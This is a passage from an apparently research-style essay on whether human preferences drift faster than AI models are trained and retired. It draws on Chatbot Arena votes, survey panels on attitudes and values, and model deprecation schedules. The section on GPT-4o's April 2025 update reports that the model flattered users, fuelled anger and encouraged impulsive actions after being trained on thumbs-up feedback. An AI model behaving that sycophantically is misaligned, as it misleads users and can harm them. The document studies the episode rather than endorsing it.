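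### What moves over months

Real changes in taste should show up in records that cover years. Some entrants in the Netflix contest predicted ratings better once they let the average rating of each user and each film vary with time, so the ratings did change over time. But Netflix collected no information on how consistently people rated, as Jasberg and Sizov point out, so it is hard to say how much of that change was a change in taste. Average ratings also change when a site changes its design, when different people join, or when its recommendations lead users to different films. And a person may become more generous, giving four stars where she once gave three, without changing her mind about which film is better.

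Votes on AI answers allow a cleaner test of that last possibility. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie or for both being bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed, so the models are unlikely to have caused any shift in the votes on a given pair.

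People became much harder to please. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder prompts seem to explain little of the increase, which was still 1.57 points a month after the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language, content, difficulty and length.

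A change in who was voting does not explain it either. Among voters whom the site recorded for at least a month, individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers also started out harsher than earlier newcomers had. The site identified voters by network address, so it may have counted several people as one voter. Chen and colleagues suggest that people got used to better AI and judged older models against it, though their data cannot separate higher standards from closer reading.

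When voters picked a winner, they chose the generally stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and this share showed no trend in 2024. The roughly seven months of 2024 data are compatible with a change of at most about two points in either direction, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same period. The share of wins going to the stronger model had dropped in 2023, when there were few votes and few models.

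If standards rise equally for both answers, the Bradley-Terry formula still predicts the same choice. A reward model trained on comparisons could therefore stay accurate while one trained on "good" and "bad" labels went out of date. Chen and colleagues corrected such labels by measuring the monthly drift on other models and subtracting it, which reduced the average rise for a given model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

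A flat average is weaker evidence that individual tastes stayed the same, because individual changes may have cancelled out. Voters also did not see the same answers again, since the models wrote new ones for each prompt.

### Liking an answer and living with it

Users who give a thumbs-up are judging a single answer, usually within moments of reading it. Their approval can differ from a considered view of the whole system, as OpenAI found after it updated GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

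The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before the launch, the company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' response. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

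This does not show that users' tastes changed within a few days. OpenAI itself decided to withdraw the update, and it did not report that the users who had liked it later turned against it. No one need have changed their mind, since a person can enjoy one flattering answer and still object to an assistant that flatters her every time.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Newer thumbs-up ratings would not have solved the problem, because they would have recorded the same momentary approval.

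### Days against months

Most of the measured instability in tastes appears within a week. In the studies of faces and shapes, the correlation between people's earlier and later preferences was 0.74 after one week and 0.6 to 0.7 after five months. If the two tasks were comparable, the additional months lowered the correlation by roughly 0.04 to 0.14, compared with 0.26 in the first week. That assumption is generous, and the longer study had only nine people. An even smaller study, which Pugach and colleagues also review, found fairly strong consistency in four adults' preferences for rectangles over about two years. The clear exception is people's standard for what counts as acceptable, which rose month after month on Chatbot Arena.

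No published study seems to have asked the same people to repeat the same comparisons of AI answers after several months or a year. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used preference datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice, so existing data can't fill the gap. One of the few studies to repeat annotations after several months, Shvets's *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), has a single participant and concerns interpretation rather than preference. An expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled what each segment did in the story. Months later, the reader divided the texts in much the same places but often chose different labels.

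A useful long-term study would have to be large. If people repeat 68% of their choices after three days, and 5% of their underlying preferences reverse over the next year, the repeat rate would fall only to about 66%. Researchers would need roughly ten thousand repeated comparisons at each interval to detect that difference reliably. Without such data, a drift large enough to matter could go undetected.

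New comparisons would capture any change in people's preferences but would be as noisy as the old ones. Developers can reduce the noise by asking the same person the same question more than once. If someone picks her favourite 80% of the time and her mistakes are independent, she will pick it at least twice in three attempts about 90% of the time.

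## How long attitudes and values last

Researchers have tracked attitudes and values for much longer than tastes. In large surveys, they have asked the same people the same questions about abortion, gender roles or the importance of obedience for years, and in some countries for decades.

These surveys support much of the defence's first premise. People often change their answers, but most of these changes don't last. Over two years, the lasting ones are usually small or affect few people. The main exceptions are opinions about issues that a whole society is rethinking and opinions that depend on current events.

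### Two explanations for a changed answer

Suppose a survey asks a woman every two years whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who does not work. She agrees the first time and disagrees the second. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) sets out two models that could explain why her answer changed.

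In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, and answers vary around it:

$$y_{it} = U_i + v_{it}$$

Here y is person i's answer at time t, U is her baseline, and v is whatever influenced her on that occasion, such as a news story or a misread question. The influence has gone by the next survey. In the active updating model, she starts from her previous answer instead:

$$y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + v_{it}$$

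Now the effect of the news story stays with her and becomes part of her new baseline.

As with Heise's method, telling these models apart takes three rounds of a survey. If dispositions are settled, the first and second answers are equally good guides to the third, and the best prediction is their average. If people update, the second answer already includes everything useful in the first, so the first adds nothing. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fit this equation:

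$$E(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \beta\,[\varphi\, y_{i2} + (1-\varphi)\, y_{i1}]$$

The weight φ is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and rises towards 1 if people update. The other main quantity, β, measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and is 0 if people answer at random.

Two yes-or-no questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, show the difference. More than 2,100 people answered each question three times, two years apart. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in Vaisey and Keskintürk (2024), *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data*.

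| Question | Answer differs, rounds 1 and 2 (two years) | Answer differs, rounds 2 and 3 (two years) | Answer differs, rounds 1 and 3 (four years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should abortion be legal for any reason? | 18% | 17% | 19% |
| Should marijuana be legal? | 15% | 16% | 18% |

After four years, 19% of people gave a different answer on abortion, hardly more than after two years. If every switch had been a lasting change, the figure would have been about 29%, so many of those who switched had switched back.

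Some of them might have switched within minutes. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, researchers who asked other questions twice in the same survey found that answers changed 23% of the time on average.

### 183 questions over four years

Kiley and Vaisey applied their test to 183 questions about attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, using three General Social Survey panels run between 2006 and 2014. Each panel lasted four years, which is longer than most AI models stay in service, as the section "How long AI models are trained and used" shows.

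Seventy-five of the questions, about 40%, showed no evidence of updating. Most of the others showed only a little, and φ was between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of the full set.

A question about whether abortion should be legal after rape showed more updating than most, with a φ of 0.62. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched between the first and second rounds. In the third round, 147 of them kept their new answer and 110 went back to the old one. If all the switches had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, would have kept the new answer by chance. Kiley and Vaisey treat the other 18 of the 147, less than 1% of the sample, as lasting changes.

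That count is probably too low. People who switch temporarily should be equally likely to go back or keep their new answer, so if 110 went back, about another 110 kept theirs by chance. This leaves 37 lasting changes, or 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey estimated that lasting change affected less than 1% of the sample on most questions and no more than 5% on any, and those figures would still be small if doubled.

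People with settled attitudes don't always answer questions about them consistently. Answers about racial stereotypes were so erratic that Kiley and Vaisey doubt those questions should stay in the survey.

In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed the same questions in each panel separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and panel. They also compared how well the rival models explained all three answers instead of only the last. The settled model fit better in 71% of the combinations and the updating model in 16%. In the rest, neither fit clearly better.

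Answers to 69 questions favoured the settled model in every panel. Answers to only three favoured updating in every panel, and those questions asked whether people read a newspaper, went to bars and had a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it.

These percentages are shares of questions, not people. Responses to a question can favour the updating model because a small minority changed their views permanently, and they can favour the settled model even though a few people changed theirs permanently. Measurement error also makes lasting change harder to detect because it pushes φ towards 0.5.

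φ also misses any change that everyone shares, which is a more serious limitation for reward learning. If every respondent became equally more favourable to an idea, the constant α would absorb the shift and φ would stay the same. The invented group A, whose members all switched from brief to detailed answers, would look settled. Vaisey and Kiley partly address this with a stricter model in which neither individuals nor the average can change. It fitted 83% of the combinations acceptably, so large shared shifts cannot have been common.

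Of the 108 questions that showed some updating in the first study, only 22 showed a consistent difference between younger and older adults in how much they changed. On most of those, younger adults changed more. For example, lasting change in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative disappeared after age 30. Older adults changed more on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people may not think about seriously until their own parents are old.

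### Longer panels and smaller changes

The sociologist Philipp Lersch objected in 2023 that four years may be too short to see people change. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues describe his results in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. Lersch analysed 428 questions from five countries, in panels lasting three to 36 years. He used a model in which each person follows their own straight line over time, which may rise, fall or stay flat. This model did best on 297 questions, the settled model on 112, and the updating model on none.

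Given enough time, people's views on most questions do change lastingly, but the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If a yes-or-no question split people evenly, their underlying views followed a bell curve, and everyone moved this far toward yes, support would rise by about three percentage points in a decade and about half a point in two years.

Lersch and his opponents therefore disagree less about the size of change than about how to describe it. Edelmann and colleagues, who include Kiley and Vaisey, propose to stop asking whether anyone changes and to measure how much change contributes to the differences between people. They divide the variation in answers into three parts: stable differences between people, steady change within people, and everything else, which includes both passing moods and error. Leaving out the third part, they calculate

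$$\omega = \frac{\text{variance from change within people}}{\text{variance from change within people} + \text{variance from stable differences}}$$

Across 609 questions from seven surveys, the median ω was 9% and the highest was 26%. Steady change typically made up 3% to 8% of all variation, while passing moods and error made up 22% to 37%. When the researchers dropped the last round of a survey, ω usually fell, so change builds up with time. However, a straight line can't capture a sudden swing that later reverses, so some real but short-lived changes of mind were counted with passing moods and error.

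An average shift of 0.07 standard deviations could mean that everyone changed slightly or that a few people changed a lot. To try to find out which, Vaisey and Keskintürk simulated 2,100 scenarios that differed in how many people changed, by how much and in which direction. They then looked for the scenarios that best reproduced the real pattern of answers.

The data on abortion attitudes fitted scenarios in which anywhere from 10% to 100% of people had changed their views. Even if researchers knew that the best-fitting scenario was true, three rounds of answers would identify only about 21% of the people who had really changed. The General Social Survey panels are therefore much better evidence about groups than about individuals, which makes it hard to tell when a personal target has gone out of date. People may also differ in how readily they change their minds. A Migration Policy Centre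 article on ten years of British panel data links changes of mind about immigration partly to lasting psychological differences.

In the best-fitting scenarios for marijuana, about a quarter to a third of people became more favourable to legalisation, by 0.7 to 1 standard deviation. This is far more change than the studies using φ suggest. But support among these people rose only from 44% to 51% over the four years, so most of those who became more favourable did not switch from opposing legalisation to supporting it. A system that had learned which side each person was on would still be right about most of them. How far a person's view must shift before they change sides depends on how close to the middle they started.

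Vaisey and Keskintürk also reported a result that fits the defence poorly. They analysed 213 Americans who answered a question about spending on immigration control 17 times in 34 weeks. In the scenarios that best fit the data, between 50% and 80% of them shifted their views by about half a standard deviation during that time. The sample was small and not nationally representative, but few other panels question people often enough to detect changes this fast.

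### Same-sex marriage and the replacement of generations

Public opinion can change even if nobody changes their mind. Older people die, younger people with different views reach adulthood, and average opinion shifts. Sociologists call this cohort replacement or generational replacement. Suppose newcomers replace 15% of a country's adults in ten years, and support for some policy is 40 points higher among the newcomers than among the people they replace. Support in the whole population then rises by six points, or just over one point every two years.

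Replacement doesn't affect a personal target, because each user still wants what they wanted before. It does slowly make a pooled target outdated, but growth can change an AI system's user base much faster, as "One user or a whole population" explains.

When a survey questions new people each time, it is easy to confuse people changing their minds with younger people replacing older ones. In the General Social Survey, support for same-sex marriage among people aged 18 to 34 rose from 47% in 2006 to 71% in 2014. But about half the people in that age group in 2006 were over 34 by 2014, and younger people had taken their place.

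It can be hard to separate generational replacement from changes of mind. National support for legalising marijuana rose by about ten points every four years in this period, and it rose by seven points in four years among panel members who answered all three times. Replacement cannot explain the rise within that fixed group, so much of the change probably came from people changing their minds in the same direction, which φ does not detect. Kiley and Vaisey, however, found little updating on legalisation and concluded that replacement was the main reason for growing support.

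Same-sex marriage provides the strongest evidence that adults change their attitudes. In one series of polls, support rose by 29 points in 11 years, too fast to be explained only by younger generations replacing older ones. Kiley and Vaisey found that people updated their views on all six questions about gay rights in their study. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes*, found that changes of mind contributed more than generational replacement to the growing acceptance of same-sex relationships between 2002 and 2018.

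*Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) followed the same 1,378 Americans from 2008 to 2016. Participants could support full marriage rights, civil unions only, or neither. Between consecutive rounds, 16% to 29% changed their answer, and support for full marriage rights rose by 13 points overall.

The share of people who switched on same-sex marriage was not dramatically higher than the 17% to 19% who switched on abortion, although the intervals and answer options were different. People who switched on abortion moved in both directions in similar numbers, so their changes largely cancelled out, while those who switched on same-sex marriage mostly became more supportive. Developers who looked only at how often people change their answers could miss an attitude that was changing throughout society.

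Lee and Mutz also asked why people had changed. When someone who knew of no gay friends or relatives came to know of one, their probability of supporting full marriage rights rose by about 20 percentage points. Support also grew among people who began attending religious services less often and among those who gained education. Together, these changes explained about 30% of the panel's rise in support.

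The rest is harder to explain. Kiley and Vaisey point to the political leaders, including Barack Obama, who came out in favour of same-sex marriage during these years. Lee and Mutz tested whether Democrats or African Americans had changed more because of Obama, and whether people had changed more in states that had recently legalised same-sex marriage. They found no support for either idea.

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, compared answers to 56 questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. Large changes were uncommon, and attitudes to homosexuality changed most consistently across the countries. Opinions on subjects that people find hard to discuss generally changed more through cohort replacement, in which younger generations take the place of older ones, perhaps because people seldom hear a reason to reconsider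 these opinions.

Even here, answers collected once would have gone out of date slowly. Support grew by a little under two points a year in Lee and Mutz's panel, and by between two and three in the fastest series of polls. A system trained on old answers would have understated support by four or five points after two years, and by much more after eight.

### Public events and private ones

Some opinions can change quickly, such as when a new president takes office. Kiley and Vaisey's highest φ, indicating the most lasting change, was for confidence in the executive branch of the American government. It was 0.95 in the panel that began in 2008, in which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first and second rounds, and 0.57 in the panel that began in 2010, in which Obama was in office throughout. Confidence in banks and expectations of finding a good job also changed lastingly in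 these years, which included the financial crisis and the recession that followed.

It is debatable whether people's attitudes changed in these cases. "The executive branch" meant a different group of people after the election, and someone may apply the same standards to two presidents and trust only one. Unless the preference data include the president's name, the old comparisons will mislead the system from inauguration day, even if the developer collected them recently.

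Private events seem to matter less, at least for politics. In *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, Keskintürk (2024) used four long-running surveys from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to study six such events: getting married, having a first child, the end of a marriage, starting work, losing a job and retiring. He compared changes in people's views after each event with changes among people who had not experienced it. The events had no substantive effect across 40 measures of political beliefs and preferences, regardless of people's age at the time or their interest in politics.

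Public events pose a greater risk than private ones to a training target that combines many users' preferences. An election or a recession can push many people's preferences the same way at once, while private events happen to different users at different times.

### Schwartz's ten values

Most research on how values change uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He proposed that people everywhere recognise the same ten basic values, which fall into four groups, but differ in how important they find each one.

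| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (excitement and novelty), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Conservation | Security, conformity (restraint of impulses that break social rules), tradition |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power (control over people and resources) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

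Openness conflicts with conservation, and self-enhancement with self-transcendence. For example, a person who follows every rule will find it hard to act independently. Because people often have to choose between values, how a person ranks them predicts her choices better than how highly she rates any one of them.

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, questioned 270 people, aged 20 to 28, three times over eight years. Rank-order stability, averaged over the ten values, rose from 0.69 in the first four years to 0.77 in the next four.

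The averages moved as well. Conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important to the group, and achievement became less so.

The most relevant result for reward learning is how stable each person's own ranking of values was. For three-quarters of participants, the correlation between their earlier and later rankings was above 0.45 over the first four years and above 0.61 over the next four. A correlation below 0.45 means that many pairs of values changed places, so after the first four years, a quarter of these young adults would have resolved many conflicts between values differently.

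There is less evidence on older adults. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) cite a 2019 review by Schuster and colleagues to support the view that values can change in adulthood, but they point out that only a few studies have followed adults over time. Most of those studies lasted between three months and three years.

One of the larger studies, by Milfont and colleagues (2016), followed 3,962 New Zealanders for three years. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu's summary, rank-order stability was moderate. For conservation values, it was lowest between the ages of 25 and 34 and highest between 67 and 73. Average ratings fell in all four groups of values. If every rating falls equally, people may have kept the same priorities but become less inclined to call anything important, much as voters on Chatbot Arena became harder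 to please.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu avoided this problem by subtracting each person's average rating from their rating of each value. They analysed 10,860 Dutch adults aged 25 to 70 between 2008 and 2019, although the average participant answered only about three times. Universalism became more important by 0.021 standard deviations a year, while stimulation and achievement each became less important by 0.015. Three of the seven values they could measure showed no significant average change. Universalism changed fastest, but at this rate it would move by only about 0.04 standard deviations in two years.

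In the same study, about half of all the variation in value scores was within people rather than between them. Not all of this reflects real change in values, because it includes passing moods and careless answers. Individual trends over time explained only 1% to 2% of the variation, so most of the variation within people followed no steady course.

Age affected the speed of change in the Dutch study too. Stimulation and achievement lost importance fastest among younger adults and hardly changed among the oldest. Smallenbroek and other colleagues had earlier found in two German studies, lasting 18 and 26 years, that changes in priorities became smaller with age. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* likewise found that stability increased with age on some of its scales. However, broad categories may hide some of the change. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes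 a large study in which narrowly defined values were much more informative about a person's stage of life than broad ones.

Major events can also change values. Smallenbroek and Stanciu list studies that found changes after terrorist attacks, the 2008 financial crisis, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, migration and having children. Migration and having children are private events, so values may respond to such events even though political attitudes apparently do not. But Keskintürk's study had comparison groups, and a study that follows only migrants cannot show how much they would have changed if they had stayed.

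### Do values outlast attitudes, and attitudes outlast tastes?

Many people would expect values to last longest and tastes to change fastest. A value such as security affects many decisions, so giving it up would mean rethinking all of them, while someone can stop liking a song without consequences. If this ordering were correct, developers could leave a model's broad priorities alone and concentrate on updating its style.

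The available correlations do not show such an ordering. In the table below, the abortion figures come from Vaisey and Keskintürk's counts, and the short-term figures for values come from studies that Smallenbroek and Stanciu summarise.

| Kind of preference | Measure | Interval | Test-retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Attractiveness of faces | One week | 0.74 |
| Taste | Geometric shapes | About five months | 0.6 to 0.7 |
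| Attitude | Legal abortion for any reason | Two years | 0.63 and 0.65 |
| Attitude | Legal abortion for any reason | Four years | 0.62 |
| Value | Schwartz's values | Six weeks | 0.75 |
| Value | Schwartz's values | One to two years | 0.56 |
| Value | Schwartz's values, young adults | Four years | 0.69 and 0.77 |

Values appear more stable over four years than over one or two, but this cannot be true in general. The figure of 0.56 comes from the same studies that Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite on migration and having children. Many of the participants may therefore have been going through unusual upheaval. Samples differ enough to hide any difference in stability between values and attitudes.

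The abortion figures also rest on a single yes-or-no question, while researchers usually score a value by averaging several ratings, which reduces noise. When Kiley and Vaisey combined six abortion questions into one scale, answers became more consistent, but the evidence of updating stayed the same. Correcting the three abortion correlations for measurement error with Heise's formula gives a true stability of about 0.95 over four years, higher than any of the uncorrected figures for values.

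Two studies of the same value may measure different things. The Dutch survey used an older questionnaire, so Smallenbroek and Stanciu had to represent hedonism by a single item, "a comfortable life". One of their two items for stimulation was "a world of beauty". Someone could come to value comfort more without becoming more hedonistic in Schwartz's sense.

Evidence that does not depend on these correlations is mixed. If values make attitudes more stable, opinions rooted in values should last longer than others. *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?* (Dias, 2025) found no compelling evidence of this in two panels with more than 22,000 people. In the General Social Survey, one of the questions with lasting change asked whether children should obey or think for themselves, which is close to Schwartz's contrast between conformity and self-direction. Most of the questions about gender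 and race showed no updating.

It is even harder to say how long tastes last, because hardly any studies have followed them for long. Noisy answers about tastes don't necessarily mean that the tastes are short-lived. Answers to an attitude question can also be noisy, as the switching on abortion shows, and still reflect a view that lasts for years.

Edelmann and colleagues' study comes closest to a fair comparison because it applies one measure to all 609 questions, which include attitudes, values and behaviour. It found large differences between topics, though it did not compare these three kinds with one another. Answers about religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties changed very little, while answers about particular leaders and parties, satisfaction with life and personal finances changed most. For a developer deciding which preferences to collect again first, a preference's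 topic is currently a better guide than whether it counts as a taste, an attitude or a value.

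## How long AI models are trained and used

The defence's second premise is that training takes weeks or months and that developers replace a model within a year or two. This is easier to check than how long preferences last, because companies announce when they release and withdraw models. The premise is about right for most recent models, but less accurate for the material that goes into a model, some of which stays in use after the model is withdrawn.

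### Why long training runs don't pay

Most of a language model's training is one long run in which it learns to predict text. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gathered the lengths of these runs for 38 frontier models. It counts a model as frontier if, at its release, it was among the five models trained with the most computing power. Since 2020, the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

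Epoch AI expects this growth to stop at around nine months. The argument comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Suppose a developer needs a finished model by some deadline and has a fixed budget. An early start leaves more time for training. A late start means better chips and better algorithms. If S is the starting date, T the deadline and g the yearly rate of progress, the amount of useful computation the developer gets is proportional to

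$$e^{gS}\,(T - S)$$

This is largest when the run lasts 1/g years, so the faster the field advances, the shorter the best run. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Together, these gains multiply what a dollar buys by 4.05 a year. The rate g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.40, so the best run lasts 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months.

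Values near the optimum give similar results. The table below applies the formula to a deadline twelve months away, with results measured in months of training with today's chips and algorithms.

| Start of the run | Length of the run | Useful computation |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 months | 12.0 |
| After 3.4 months | 8.6 months | 12.8 |
| After 6 months | 6 months | 12.1 |
| After 9 months | 3 months | 8.6 |

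A training run of six or twelve months achieves only about 6% less than one of nearly nine months. An 18-month run would be a mistake, because a rival could start more than nine months later and finish on the same day with about 40% more training done.

The estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI puts the limit at 6.1 to 14.2 months and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, give or take a couple of years. If run length grows by a factor of 1.4 a year until then, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would last seven to eight months. Sevilla and colleagues originally found limits from 6.5 months to 3.6 years, depending on whether only chips improve or algorithms also improve and budgets grow.

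Some of the assumptions are doubtful. New generations of chips arrive every year or two, so a developer who postpones a three-month run by a few weeks will usually train on the same chips. A company can also keep using its chips after the run, so buying them late is less wasteful than the formula implies. Developers have often trained on chips that were already a couple of years old, so they don't seem to time their runs carefully. They probably think more about how much the model is still improving and the customers they lose by releasing it late.

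The formula may poorly describe how companies decide, but it could still be roughly right about the upper limit on the length of a training run. Even if chips never got better, progress in algorithms would make runs of more than about eleven months inefficient, and a developer in a hurry will stop sooner.

### From the main run to the release

The main training run has little to do with preferences, because reward learning comes afterwards. Its length doesn't affect how old the comparisons are at release if developers collect them after the run, but comparisons reused from an earlier model get older for as long as the run lasts.

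Developers rarely publish how long preference training takes or how long a finished model waits for testing and release, but release dates give a rough idea. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released GPT-5 to developers on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 13 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra followed between March and September 2026. These releases came four to fourteen weeks apart. If a main run takes seven months, either several runs overlapped or some of these models share a main run and differ only in their later training.

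The time from user feedback to a new model is known approximately in one case. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back because some paying users preferred its warmth and conversational style. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that this feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 came out about three months after the complaints, which included the time needed to decide what to change, make the changes and test the result. The feedback may have guided the design of the new models without becoming preference data, so this is only weak evidence of how fast reward learning can be.

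### Service lives

Developers' software sends requests to models through an application programming interface (API). Developers can usually ask for a snapshot, a version of a model that the company does not change. The table shows how long some well-known models were available to developers.

| Model | Release | End of developer access | Service life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 snapshot | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 months |
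| GPT-4, June 2023 snapshot | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 30 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 snapshot | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 27 February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | Under 5 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 21 months |
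| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, first version | June 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
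| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | Not before 16 October 2026 | At least 16 months |

The release dates for OpenAI's models come from the company's changelog, except for the two GPT-4 snapshots, whose names include their dates. Most of the end dates for its models come from *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that reproduces an official announcement and includes a user's list of shutdowns. The dates for Gemini, Google's model, come from Google Cloud.

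The end dates for Anthropic's Claude models come from the company's *Model deprecations*. The full names of the Claude models in the table also contain a date, but the release can come later. For example, Opus 3's name contains 29 February 2024, but Anthropic released it in March. The table therefore gives only the month for Claude releases.

Scheduled shutdowns do not always happen on time. The user's list first gave 16 January 2026 for a small programming model but noted that it still worked on the 20th, and a later version gave 12 February. The large round of shutdowns on 23 October 2026 did take place, as Batista (2026) reported four days later in *Fim de uma era*. Batista also gives the January 2027 date for GPT-4.1 and later snapshots of GPT-4o. On 24 November, Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) listed GPT-5's last day among coming deadlines.

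Both GPT-4 snapshots, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o lasted longer than the "year or two" in the premise. The 2025 models in the table stay within that range.

### Are service lives getting shorter?

Newer models appear to have shorter lives in the table, but this could be misleading. A model released in 2025 and retired by the end of 2026 cannot have lasted more than two years, so a comparison of retired models alone would show shorter lives for newer models even if companies had not changed how long they keep models in use.

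Anthropic's figures mostly avoid this problem because nearly all of its 2025 models have an end date. Its 2024 models lasted between 12 and 25 months. Of the seven 2025 models on its list, six have retired or will retire after 12 to 15 months, and the seventh, Haiku 4.5, was still active in early December 2026 at nearly 14 months. The longest lifespans have disappeared, while the shortest are still about 12 months. That minimum may not fall soon, since Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, as retiring no sooner than November 2027, and gives its other recent models a similar minimum of about a year.

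The evidence is weaker for OpenAI. GPT-5 will have lasted a little over half as long as the first GPT-4o snapshot, and the other main models from the first half of 2025 will have lasted 18 to 21 months. But as of July 2026, OpenAI had not announced end dates for the fixed snapshots of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the record for 2025 is incomplete. GPT-4.5 shouldn't count towards a trend, because OpenAI released it as a research preview.

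Companies withdraw models mainly to save money and computing capacity. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. A company that released a new model every two months and kept each for three years would be running 18 at once. Frequent releases therefore shorten the time each model stays in service, unless models become much cheaper to run.

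### ChatGPT users and developers

Most people use a model through an app, where it is usually available for less time than it is to developers. The times below start from the release to developers, which came at about the same time as the release in ChatGPT.

| Model | Time in ChatGPT | Time open to developers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21 months | 29 months (May 2024 snapshot) |
| GPT-4.5 | 16 months (as scheduled) | Under 5 months |
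| GPT-5 | 6 months | 16 months (as scheduled) |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 months | No end date as of July 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 months | No end date as of July 2026 |

The ChatGPT dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, except for the retirement of GPT-5.2 on 12 June 2026, which Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) recorded. OpenAI also plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats on 23 December 2026, less than six months after its release, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

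GPT-4.5 is the exception, since developers lost it almost a year before ChatGPT's paying users were due to. A single service life for a model would be wrong for either developers or ChatGPT users. The difference also confuses users. In *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*, a forum member complains of losing the model in June when OpenAI's documentation had given an August date, which was for developers.

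Even the time a model was available in ChatGPT can overstate how long most people used it. OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day by January 2026. Some business customers could use it for longer, until 3 April 2026, inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular purpose), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Organisations with Enterprise and Edu accounts can also turn some older models back on for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

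A Claude model's retirement date can depend on where a customer gets the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model on the platforms it operates, but some partner companies run Claude on their own cloud services and set their own retirement dates.

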